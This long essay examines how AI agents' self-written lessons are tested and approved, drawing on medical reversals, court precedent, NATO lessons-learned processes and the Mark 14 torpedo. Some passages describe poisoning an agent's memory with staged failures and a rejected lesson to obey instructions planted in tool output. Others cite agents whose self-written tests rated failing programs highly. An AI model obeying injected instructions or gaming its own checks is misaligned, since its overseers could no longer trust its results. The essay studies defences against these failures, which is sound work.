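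An agent that opens an old run is in some ways better informed than a judge who rereads a precedent. The log contains every action and its result, whereas a judgment contains only the facts the earlier court chose to include. But the judge gets a reason the court settled on after hearing both sides, while the agent gets only a model's guess about why the run turned out as it did. A judge whose case falls under the ratio also has to follow the precedent or explain why it doesn't apply, whereas the WikiTrace agent can ignore its instructions and act on a lesson without opening any old run.

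Lee and colleagues didn't test planted cases. If the agent opened the run behind "Use Zanric for exports", it would find a genuine success, but it might also notice the obsolete file format and that tonight's file is different. It would first need a reason to open the run. WikiTrace gave the agent every lesson at the start of each task, which was practical because each memory came from only 38 to 54 training tasks. With a much larger playbook, the agent would have to search for relevant lessons and might find the bad rule without the conflicting lesson that would have prompted it to check.

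## Testing a rule before it is adopted

An agent with "Use Zanric for exports" in its playbook may never look back at the run that led to the rule, so testing the rule before adopting it would have been a better safeguard. The agent could run some ordinary exports with the rule and some without it, and compare the success rates. Medicine has the best-developed methods for such comparisons, but doctors have often adopted a treatment first and tested it properly years later.

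### Treatments that failed a late test

A *medical reversal* occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or less intensive one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials. One concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Harmful side effects were more common with the stockings (5% against 1%).

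How common reversals seem depends heavily on which studies a survey counts. The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. The other 1,373 trials tested practices that doctors had not yet adopted. An earlier survey of a single journal, summarised in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, found a higher share, and a survey of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found a lower one.

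| Survey | Reversals among all studies counted | Reversals among tests of established practice |
|---|---|---|
| One general medical journal, 2001–2010 | 11% | 40% |
| Three general medical journals, 2003–2017 | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 4% | 13% |

These figures don't measure how much of medical practice doesn't work. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The surveys also leave out practices that nobody has tested.

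Some of the reversals rest on weak evidence. In one trial, women offered yearly mammograms from about age 40 had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer than women who received usual care, but the uncertainty ranged from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal, although the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. They also counted a sleeping-pill trial with only 46 participants. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%. The researchers found no review for the rest.

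### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known reversal began with plausible reasoning, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm, so a drug that suppresses the extra beats should save lives.

Flecainide was very good at suppressing extra heartbeats. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which one dose stopped the extra beats in every patient for between one hour and a day. The US regulator approved the drug for a serious rhythm disorder in 1984, according to *Flecainide How and When*, and doctors also gave drugs of this kind to people who had survived a heart attack.

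The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then counted deaths, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the figures. The trial enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors with at least six extra heartbeats an hour; 755 received either flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at about 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo.

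In GRADE's terms, the earlier evidence was indirect, because it measured heartbeats and doctors wanted to prevent deaths. An agent can make the same mistake if it judges a lesson by how many error messages it sees. If it learns to skip the final check that an exported file has arrived, it will see fewer errors, but more files will go missing unnoticed.

Philosophers often cite CAST to show that statistics are better evidence than reasoning about how a drug works. Bennett Holman disagrees. He thinks the drug industry's financial interests badly distorted the research. His account gives a reason to ask who ran the earlier studies, but even an honest study of heartbeats couldn't have shown whether patients lived longer.

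Doctors also later extended the lesson of CAST to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, and avoided giving them flecainide, although the trial had included only heart attack survivors. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went beyond the evidence. A good test supports a rule only for cases like the ones it included.

### Letting lower courts try different answers

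A supreme court can wait while lower courts try different legal rules, though it can't assign those rules to people at random. US federal appeals courts in different regions don't bind each other, so two regions may give opposite answers to the same question for years. Lawyers call this *percolation*. *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021) discusses a recent abortion case in which the US Supreme Court declined to answer one question because it wanted more lower courts to address it first.

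As with Mexico's five matching rulings, agreement among several courts is strong evidence only if they reached their answers independently. Judges in different regions read each other's opinions, so their rulings are probably only partly independent.

*Twelve sisters* examined 151 of these disagreements, in areas such as employment discrimination and police searches, and found little evidence of learning in how courts resolved them. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes a study by the legal scholar Aaron-Andrew Bruhl of three recent years of Supreme Court decisions. When most lower courts agreed, the Court seemed more likely to side with them, but the evidence was weak and the Court sometimes sided with the minority.

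The Court also chooses cases for other reasons. *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* found that it more often takes up questions that divide judges along ideological lines. And waiting harms people who live under the wrong answer. Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat the decision whether to wait as a trade-off between learning from another ruling and ending a harmful conflict. *Legal Uniformity in American Courts* found that the Supreme Court resolves only about a third of conflicts, and the rest keep producing lawsuits.

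Even if the rulings were independent, the Court would learn from them mainly what other judges think of a rule. Its effects would be hard to measure by comparing what happens to people in each region, because the regions differ in many other ways. A developer could test rules for agents more reliably by giving copies of an agent different playbooks, assigning them the same tasks and counting the successes.

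### Trying to break a lesson

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose a test of this kind for each new lesson. They let an agent write lessons freely after its tasks, then compared its results with and without each lesson on similar tasks, on tasks that looked similar but called for something else, and on tasks it had already solved. Many lessons helped with the similar tasks but did harm elsewhere. Broad lessons without clear conditions did considerably more harm than specific ones, and adding a condition often repaired a harmful lesson.

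The Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution method starts by restating a lesson in four parts. The *precondition* is the situation in which the lesson applies, and the *behaviour* is what the agent should do differently. The *expected effect* is a result that software can check, and the *verifier* scores the task. In one example, the lesson applies when a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates. The agent should select the round-trip option and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that contains both dates, and the verifier checks the booking database.

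The system then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three sets of tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Tasks | What it measures | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 8 that the lesson should help | Average change in score | At least 0.03 (η) |
| *P* | 16 built to break the lesson | Share on which the score falls or the expected effect is missing | At most 0.05 (δ) |
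| *D* | 16 that the agent already solves | Average loss, ignoring any gains | At most 0.01 (β) |

The system commits the lesson to memory only if all three conditions hold:

*G* ≥ η, *P* ≤ δ and *D* ≤ β

A single failure on the 16 tasks built to break the lesson is a failure rate of 6.25%, which is enough to block the lesson under the default limit. Some of these tasks are at the edge of the precondition, and others resemble the original case but need a different action.

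If a lesson helps but fails some of the other tests, the system may narrow its precondition once and test it again. One calendar lesson told the agent to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help, but failed three of the 16 tasks designed to break it, because some users wanted a second event or only a new reminder. The system narrowed the lesson to apply only when the user asked to change an event's time and exactly one event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, the failures disappeared, and the system kept the lesson.

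Another lesson was to obey urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. It helped on several of the target tasks, so a test that measured only improvement would have accepted it. But it failed five of the 16 tasks designed to break it, some of which contained planted instructions. The system rejected the lesson because no simple condition separated the good uses from the bad ones.

In the main experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6% of the lessons the system kept did harm on separate tasks, compared with 7.9% for ACE. The next table shows the results when Tang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time.

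| Version | Harmful lessons among those kept | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| No narrowing | 4.4% | 75.4% |
| No tasks already solved | 8.1% | 76.9% |
| No tasks that the lesson should help | 8.2% | 74.9% |
| Language model as judge instead of a verifier | 9.4% | 74.1% |
| No tasks built to break the lesson | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Free-form lessons without the four parts | 11.3% | 72.9% |

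Restating the lesson made the largest difference on both measures, probably because the other steps need a clear precondition. The 3.6% includes only lessons that did measurable harm, so some of the rest may have been useless.

This test would very probably stop the bad rule about Zanric. On eight ordinary exports, the worse tool would beat Ellery by luck only about 8% of the time, and it would almost certainly fail some of the 16 exports that the agent had already solved. The test should also expose a staged failure of Ellery, because Ellery would work in the reruns unless the attacker could interfere with those too. But the system would probably lose the correct rule about the obsolete file format, because it narrows a lesson only if the broad version helps.

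### Sound verifiers and fair tests

The low rate of harmful lessons was measured on benchmarks with reliable verifiers. Agents that write their own tests can badly overrate their own work. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to improve programs that play Atari games and maintain the programs' tests. In Pong, six of the seven models finished with programs that scored −21, the worst possible result, while the models' own tests gave those programs between 83% and 100%.

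The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new version with the old one and showed the agent only whether the new version had passed. This improved the final score in Breakout, another Atari game, for all six models they tried. GPT-5.5's average rose from 7.4 to 15.2, but only to 8.3 when the agent could also see the check's scores. Results varied a lot over the three runs of each version, and game programs are different from playbooks. Still, an agent that can see the scores can try to raise them instead of trying to play well.

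The test tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. Tang and colleagues used old tasks, variations on the original case and tasks suggested by a language model. Their mathematical guarantee covers only tasks drawn in the same way. If none of the test tasks involves a very large file, a lesson that fails only on very large files will pass.

A flawed lesson can pass a small number of tasks by luck. If it fails one in ten of the tasks meant to break it, it has about a 19% chance of passing all 16. The lesson would have to pass 59 tasks without a failure for the system to be 95% sure that its true failure rate is below 5%.

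Strict limits can also block harmless lessons when the tools are unreliable. Suppose a lesson has no effect on exports, and the agent uses Ellery whether or not it has the lesson. Ellery fails about one run in six in either case. If the system runs 16 exports, once with the lesson and once without, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will succeed without the lesson and fail with it. The system would wrongly count that failure as damage from the lesson. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise by repeating runs or using the same random settings both ways, but temporary faults on a real server can't be reproduced on demand.

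Testing a lesson on 40 tasks takes 80 runs, even if the agent does each task only once with the lesson and once without it, and the system may propose three lessons after a single task. That could be practical for short coding problems with automatic tests. For an export that takes an hour, or a task that sends real emails, the agent would need a realistic simulation that takes little time and compute.

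### Testing many lessons

Even a good test lets through many useless lessons when most of the candidates are useless. Suppose an agent writes 200 lessons, of which 20 are useful, and a test passes 80% of the useful ones and 5% of the useless ones. The agent keeps 16 useful lessons and 9 useless ones, so 36% of its new playbook is useless, and expecting only 5% would be another case of base-rate neglect.

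A second test on fresh tasks removes most of the useless lessons, but also some of the useful ones.

| Stage | Useful lessons | Useless lessons | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| After the first test | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| After a second test on fresh tasks | About 13 | About 0.5 | 3% |

The tasks must be new, because a lesson that passed by luck may pass again on the same tasks. Starting with better candidate lessons would also help. If half of the 200 lessons were useful, the first test would leave 80 useful lessons and five useless ones.

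*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly changed their own prompts, memory and ways of working. Under a simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score on a sample of test tasks, an average of 45.59% of the changes kept brought no real improvement.

The paper's own method, TRUST, limits errors over the whole series of changes and requires stronger evidence when little of that allowance remains. This cut the share to 2.78%, but TRUST also accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about half for the simple rule. The final gains were close, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule. The main benefit was stability, because agents using the simple rule lost about five points at some stage and those using TRUST lost almost none. Two stricter methods accepted hardly any changes,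 and in most settings the agents using them didn't improve at all.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that an agent that reuses the same test tasks also gradually fits its changes to them, because its later proposals respond to the earlier scores. With their method, the agent learns only which change won, if any, and the test becomes stricter as the number of possible histories grows. In trials on programs that classify types of forest, the method kept no useless or harmful changes, while other methods kept them up to 20.7% of the time. Its final performance was nearly the same as that of the best other method. However, an evaluation set in these trials had at least 2,000 examples, and few agents have that many test tasks.

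*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) shows how misleading results on the original tasks can be. The paper's agent rewrites its notes after a set of household tasks and keeps the new version only if it does better on separate tasks. Without this check, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it had learned from and 33 points lower on new ones. Another system that rewrote its notes without such a check was among the best on household tasks, but in a simulated shop it scored 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the same model without notes.

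### Admission tests for skills

Agents increasingly share what they have learned as *skills*, folders of instructions and sometimes programs that an agent reads when a task calls for them. Public directories list hundreds of thousands of them. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), some systems run a new skill against tests before saving it, while others rely on a language model, formal safety rules or a person. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) warns that when the system generates the tests itself, a pass may show only that the skill runs without failing immediately.

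Skills are worth testing because they don't always help. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites a benchmark in which skills prepared by people raised agents' success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When an agent wrote its own skills, its success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with none. In another benchmark, 92 of 98 skills had no clear effect.

A directory can easily ruin a test by running it badly. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, a standard statistical test passed up to 34.5% of useless skills when the directory checked after every task and stopped as soon as the result looked good. When the directory compared a skill with old results and the underlying model had improved in the meantime, every method they tried passed at least 65% of useless skills, because the skill got credit for the model's improvement. The directory therefore needs to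 run the agent with and without the skill during the same period.

Authors can also keep submitting versions of a skill until one passes. Under a test that was valid for any single attempt, a useless skill submitted 20 times eventually passed 42.4% of the time. Treating all versions as one series and requiring more evidence at each attempt reduced that rate to 2.4%. An agent that rewords a rejected lesson and tests it again gets the same unfair advantage, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

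Reliable tests need more tasks than most agents have. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill needs 56 test tasks, or 135 if the directory also limits errors across its whole library. The benchmark they used had 18 comparisons per skill. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) describes a system that tries each skill on at most four matching tasks and accepts any improvement. A useless skill that changes the result on half of all tasks, helping and hurting equally often, would pass a four-task test about 36% of the time. The system also compares each skill with an empty library, so its test can't show whether two skills that work well separately interfere with each other.

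Some valuable lessons would fail almost any of these tests. "Make a backup before deleting a database" might prevent one disaster in 1,000 runs. On ordinary tasks, that is a gain of 0.001, far below the 0.03 that Tang and colleagues require. The lesson would pass on test tasks in which deletions go wrong, but a developer could build those only if someone had already thought of the danger and could reproduce it safely. Otherwise, somebody has to decide without a test whether to adopt the rule.

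## Who approves a lesson and puts it into practice

Armed forces can't properly test most of their lessons before adopting them, because nobody can fight the same battle with and without a new rule. They rely on officers who decide, at several points, whether a report goes further. If a patrol loses radio contact in a valley, for example, these officers decide whether its report leads to better radios for the whole force or is just archived.

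### A radio report in NATO

The patrol leader first writes an observation, using NATO's form to describe what happened, what should have happened, the root cause and what to do about it. The leader may know only that the radio went dead, so the first explanation is often a guess. The report then goes into an online portal. NATO processes lessons on a classified network, so a unit in the field may have to fill in an offline form for someone to upload later.

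A lessons learned staff officer at the patrol's headquarters accepts or rejects the observation, and should tell the patrol leader if it is rejected. Other users can still find a rejected report in the portal's archive, but only the portal's central managers can reopen it.

If the officer accepts the report, the next step is to find the cause. The hills may have blocked the signal, the batteries may have been old, or the patrol may have used the wrong frequency. Each cause needs a different remedy, probably from a different office. NATO's handbook suggests simple techniques, such as asking "why" five times and interviewing people before they disperse. It also encourages officers to merge similar reports, so that commanders consider one strong proposal instead of a dozen weak ones. This saves work, but the merged version should still show whether the dozen reports came from twelve separate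 patrols or all from the same night.

The headquarters' leaders then decide whether to endorse the analysis. If they do, it becomes a lesson identified and goes to a *tasking authority*, a headquarters with the power to order the remedy. The tasking authority can approve the lesson and commit people and money to it, or "note" it, which means acknowledging it, explaining why no action will follow and closing the file. There may be a good reason not to act, such as new radios already on order.

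After approval, the tasking authority gives the work to an *action body*. A signals school, for example, might write a plan and change its training. The last step, which NATO calls *validation*, is to check that the remedy worked. Sending another patrol through the same valley would be a good check, but the handbook requires validation only "when necessary" and often accepts an expert's opinion as validation.

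| Step | Who decides | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Staff officer at the patrol's headquarters | Accept or reject |
| Endorsement | Leaders of that headquarters | Endorse, ask for more analysis or reject |
| Approval | Tasking authority | Approve, note or ask for more analysis |
| Validation | Tasking authority, sometimes with an outside expert | Accept the remedy or send it back for more work |

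The headquarters that ordered the remedy therefore also decides how hard to look for signs that it failed. The handbook recommends having an independent expert do the check when there is time, and checking more thoroughly when a remedy affects something critical or has wide effects.

Every step that can stop a bad lesson can also stop a good one. If each of the first three steps lets through 80% of sound lessons, about half will reach an action body. When the same headquarters would both endorse and approve a lesson, NATO allows it to do both in a single decision, which is faster but removes a second opinion.

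### Two meanings of "validated"

American forces use the word "validation" for a much earlier step, before anyone has fixed anything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. The U.S. Army's 2022 regulation defines validation as a review of whether an observation is accurate, relevant and potentially useful.

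| | Check on the report | Check on the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Review | Validation |
| US joint forces | Validation | Evaluation |
| US Army | Validation | Assessment |

In the American system, a validated observation about radios has passed a review, while in NATO's system a validated remedy is supposed to have solved the problem. An officer who doesn't know which system a document came from could easily mistake an untested idea for a proven one.

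The joint policy also requires each service to run its own programme, as the U.S. Space Force's *SPFI 10-1302* (2025) explains. In the Army, problems that one office can't solve go to a forum with three levels: a working group of staff officers, a council of colonels and a committee of generals. If the patrol only needed better training, a school could probably provide it. New radios for the whole force would need support at a much higher level.

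The Army calls a lesson a *trend* when at least three validated observations from multiple sources support it within a reasonable period. This usefully guards against a single odd report, but it ignores the patrols that had no trouble. Suppose 1,000 patrols go out in a year and radios fail by chance on one in 50. About 20 patrols would have radio failures to report, so the Army could easily find a trend even if the radios were working as well as could be expected.

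The Army also requires its published lessons to protect the identity and performance of people and units. Soldiers may report their own mistakes more honestly if they don't expect their unit to be named. But readers can't tell whether two similar lessons came from the same unit unless the Army keeps that information internally and checks it for them.

### Lessons that change nothing

In 1995 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the armed services' lessons learned programmes. Its report, *Potential to Use Lessons Learned to Avoid Past Mistakes Is Largely Untapped*, found that units kept repeating many of the same mistakes in major exercises and operations, including some that could have led troops to fire on their own side. The auditors criticised gaps in what the services collected, too little analysis of trends and weak follow-up.

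The services have rewritten their rules in the three decades since the audit, but the Army's current regulation still gives units little reason to care whether a lesson works. Units that have to run a lessons programme must inspect it at least once every five years, using a list of eight questions. They cover matters such as whether the unit has appointed and trained a lessons manager, written a policy and submitted its reports. None covers whether a lesson solved a problem, so a unit could pass every inspection and still lose radio contact in the same valley each year.

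The regulation also reflects a 2018 decision to stop requiring brigades and smaller units to take part. A patrol belongs to one of these units, so its commander has to report only if the Army orders a report for a particular deployment or exercise. This saves busy units some paperwork, but it means the Army learns mostly from units that volunteer or that it chooses to study.

A related problem, according to NATO's handbook, is that many staff think having a lessons officer frees them from learning anything themselves. If a lesson concerns logistics, the logisticians have to change how they work, and the lessons officer can't do that for them. *Why Are Lessons Not Learned* (Garcia de Paredes, 2020) puts more blame on incompatible software. Organisations without a common data standard have to copy and paste lessons between systems. Better software would help lessons reach the right office,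 but that office might still note them and do nothing.

### The Army's new system

The Army recently closed the office that ran its programme. *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026) reports that many staff from the Center for Army Lessons Learned have moved to a new directorate, which also works on changes to doctrine, training and organisation. Paul Reese, the directorate's acting director at the time, said the Army now had "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment under one organization".

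Because of this, fewer lessons should get lost between offices. But the directorate will also assess changes it recommended itself, so it has a reason to find that they worked. Reese said that faster recommendations would be one of the first signs of success and the full results might take a year or two to appear. Speed is easier to measure, but the directorate could also become faster by recommending changes on weaker evidence.

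The Army is also using AI to search its lessons. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes VICTOR, an app that answers soldiers' questions using doctrine and other soldiers' experience. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it in August 2026. It combines a discussion forum with a chatbot whose answers, according to NDTV, link to relevant posts by other service members. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army had begun loading more than 1,600 databases into VICTOR and planned to start releasing it in October.

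The databases contain approved doctrine as well as reports from individual units. A soldier in a valley with no signal may get another patrol's workaround in seconds, long before a committee would have approved it. A good workaround could save lives. But an answer that combines the two may make one patrol's guess look like approved doctrine, and a soldier in a hurry probably won't open the links to check.

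Reese expects VICTOR to help the Army decide what to change, based partly on observations from Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon. People would still make the final decisions. VICTOR would also show when a large share of the force isn't following doctrine. That could mean the doctrine is wrong or that soldiers haven't learned it, and someone would have to find out which.

Doctrine writers already use AI in a similar way. One of them told the military news site Task & Purpose that he can give the AI 10, 20 or 30 documents and ask what they have in common. The writers then take the result to experts. The experts should also check whether the documents share a source.

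### The torpedo that passed its tests

Approval works badly if the people who decide can't believe a report that they are wrong. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had a secret exploder that a ship's magnetic field was supposed to set off as the torpedo passed underneath. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for designing and testing the torpedo, and it also judged the complaints about it.

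In December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes in several attacks and sank nothing. Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975) describes how the submarine's captain, Tyrell Jacobs, came to suspect the torpedoes. Other captains had similar trouble, but the Bureau of Ordnance mostly blamed the crews for bad aim or poor maintenance. This explanation was plausible at first, because submarines often miss even with good torpedoes. But the Bureau could explain any number of misses this way, so further reports did little to change its mind.

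The Bureau trusted its tests, which had been poor. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy was reluctant to blow them up. In 1926 it had fired two live torpedoes with an early magnetic exploder at an old submarine, and one failed to explode. Later tests used practice torpedoes, which were lighter than armed ones and ran closer to the surface. Water flowing past the depth control also made it give a false reading at speed. The recorder that testers used to check the depth had the same fault, so both instruments gave the same wrong depth.

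Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in western Australia, ran his own test in June 1942. His crews fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured how far below the surface the holes were. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet went through at 25. The Bureau objected to how he had prepared the torpedoes, so he repeated the test. In August the Bureau accepted that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep.

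Correcting the depth made two other faults easier to see. One was that the magnetic exploder often went off too early. In June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the submarines under his command to disconnect it. Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, commanded submarines outside Nimitz's authority and kept it in use for several more months.

The remaining fault was in the backup exploder, meant to work when the torpedo struck a ship. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* disabled a large Japanese ship, moved into an ideal firing position and hit it repeatedly with torpedoes that didn't explode, so bad aim couldn't be the explanation. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had his staff drop dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate. About 70% of those that landed squarely failed, because the impact jammed the firing pin, while those that struck at an angle failed about half as often.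 The crews with the best aim had therefore been the most likely to get a dud. The Navy had corrected the main faults by the autumn of 1943, nearly two years after Jacobs's patrol.

Lockwood's net test persuaded the Bureau after the crews' reports had failed to, because it measured depth without relying on the crews' word or the Bureau's instruments. An approver who doubts a report can often arrange a cheap test of this kind. If the approver also designed what is being tested, someone else should be able to order the test.

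### China's approved cases

The body that approves a rule can also choose the case it comes from. In 2010 China's Supreme People's Court set up a system of *guiding cases*, which other courts should refer to when they decide similar disputes. A local court can recommend one of its judgments to the high court of its province, which can pass it on to the Supreme People's Court. Lawyers, scholars and members of the legislature can also suggest cases. Staff at the Supreme People's Court review and edit the candidates, and a committee of its senior judges decides which become guiding cases.

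The first guiding case, published in 2011, involved a home buyer in Shanghai who had seen the same property through several estate agents. He bought it through one that offered a lower price, and another agent sued him for breaking a promise not to bypass that agent. The courts ultimately sided with the buyer because he had found the property through channels open to the public. The published version begins with a short statement of the rule, so later judges don't have to work out which part of the judgment matters.

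This system partly answers Schauer's worry about unusual cases, because the court can look for a typical one, and being typical is one of the official reasons for choosing a case. Other official reasons are that a case is difficult, is new or has attracted wide public attention, and these may well favour unusual cases. The court can also start from the rule it wants and look for a case to illustrate it. The system is then rather like legislation, and the case provides little independent evidence that the rule is good.

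Careful selection is also slow. The court approved just over 200 guiding cases in the first 12 years, while Chinese courts handle tens of millions of disputes a year. By the end of 2019, researchers at a Peking University legal database had found about 5,100 judgments that used a guiding case. About a third of the 139 guiding cases then available had never been used. These figures probably miss some judges who followed a guiding case without mentioning it. In 2024 the court opened a much larger database of reviewed cases, which gives judges more cases to draw on but has less authority.

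Under rules from 2015, a judge can cite a guiding case as a reason for a decision but not as its legal basis. If one side relies on a guiding case, the judge has to respond to it in the judgment. Similarly, when an agent's playbook contains a lesson that fits the task, the agent could record whether it followed the lesson and why. It could still depart from a bad lesson, and a reviewer could see which lessons it often rejects.

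### Dividing the work for an agent

Many agents have no equivalent of the staff officer or the tasking authority. The model that does the task often writes the lessons too, as in ACE and ReasoningBank. If it gets the cause of Ellery's failure wrong, the same error will probably affect both how it does the task and the lessons it writes.

A developer could divide the work into four roles.

| Role | In NATO | For an agent |
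|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The patrol leader | The agent that did the task, with a log that ordinary software writes |
| Analyst | The staff officer and a specialist | A separate session that sees the log and other runs |
| Approver | The tasking authority | A test, another model or a person who can reject the lesson |
| Owner | The action body | A named person or team responsible for the rule and its results |

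The owner is probably the role that agent systems neglect most. An agent that learns from a failed export can usually only write a note to itself. The person who runs the export system could make Ellery retry automatically after a temporary error, which would help more than any note about choosing tools. The owner would also have a reason to notice if a new rule caused more exports to fail.

ACE gained little from a separate reflector, which suggests that separating the roles does little if the same model fills all of them with the same information. The analyst needs to see something the reporter didn't, such as the earlier runs of each tool. Hiding the reporter's explanation until the analyst has formed its own may also help.

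A language model is also a weaker approver than a good test. Tang and colleagues' system kept more harmful lessons when a language model replaced the verifier. This is among the most direct evidence available, but it doesn't show how much worse the playbook would have been with no approver.

### Reviewers that share the same errors

Using a different model to approve lessons should help, but perhaps less than a developer would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

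*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither tested how models approve lessons. But Nakayashiki's experiment with current models also suggests that different models share weaknesses, because the six that clearly followed lessons from chance failures came from six different companies.

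Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 out of 100 bad lessons, and any reviewer can reject a lesson. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, only about one bad lesson in 100 gets past all of them. But if 15 of the 20 lessons each reviewer misses are the same for all three, those 15 will get through however many similar reviewers the developer adds.

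Extra reviewers also reject more good lessons. If each one independently rejects 10% of them by mistake, three together will reject about 27%. The developer in the second example would lose many more good lessons and still keep most of the bad ones. The developer would do better to replace two of the reviewers with different kinds of check, such as a comparison with the run log and a few test exports.

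A person is less likely to share a model's particular mistakes, but a well-written lesson can still persuade someone who hasn't looked at the evidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions with advice from an AI system. When the system explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. An approver should therefore see the log before the agent's explanation. In the failed export, an approver who had seen Ellery's record first would be harder to convince that the tool was the problem.

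No one can study every note this closely, and frequent requests encourage careless approval. NATO advises checking critical and wide-ranging remedies more thoroughly, and the same approach could decide which notes get close review. A note about one obsolete file format could go through an automatic test. A ban on a widely used tool, or a rule that lets agents delete data without asking, should go to a person who knows the system and has time to look at the evidence.

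## Withdrawing a rule when its case falls

Whoever approves a rule can judge only the evidence available at the time. If the case behind the rule later proves unsound, somebody has to learn of it, find every rule that depends on that case and decide which ones to withdraw. European heart specialists took nearly three years to do this after losing the main evidence for one of their recommendations.

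### The DECREASE trials

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, so doctors hoped that starting patients on these drugs beforehand would prevent heart attacks and deaths. Much of the support for this practice came from DECREASE, a series of trials led by Don Poldermans at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The first trial, published in 1999, had 112 high-risk patients. Within 30 days, 34% of those given standard care alone had a heart attack or died of heart problems, compared with 3.4% of those who also took a beta-blocker.

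In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) advised doctors to start beta-blockers before high-risk surgery and in patients with known heart disease. Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. A much larger trial, POISE, had found in 2008 that more patients died on a beta-blocker than on a placebo. But when the committee combined the trials, the DECREASE results made the overall effect on deaths look neutral, so the committee could focus on the heart attacks the drugs prevented.

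Erasmus dismissed Poldermans for scientific misconduct in November 2011. He accepted that he had been careless but denied doing anything wrong on purpose. The hospital's investigators judged the data for one of the trials fictitious. They couldn't find any patient record forms for another trial, which had 101 patients. They didn't examine the 1999 trial, because their inquiry went back only ten years, so nobody knows whether it was sound.

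The guideline stayed in force. The ESC told critics that it reflected many studies and a discussion among many experts, not one person's position. That was probably true, but it didn't show what the experts would have recommended without DECREASE. In 2014, a group of British researchers published a meta-analysis that excluded DECREASE and pooled the nine remaining trials, which had 10,529 patients. In the beta-blocker groups 162 patients died, compared with 129 in placebo groups of almost exactly the same size. The researchers estimated that the drugs increased the risk of death by 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 60%. The drugs prevented some heart attacks but caused more strokes and more cases of dangerously low blood pressure.

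Defenders of the treatment reasonably pointed out that POISE accounted for 226 of the 291 deaths, and that the numbers in the other eight trials together were almost equal, at 33 and 32. POISE also started patients on what some doctors considered a high dose, only two to four hours before surgery. A lower dose, started weeks earlier and adjusted for each patient, might be safer. But the main evidence for this approach was DECREASE, and the investigators had found no sign that Poldermans's team adjusted the doses as described. Without POISE, there is therefore too little evidence to recommend the treatment or to warn against it.

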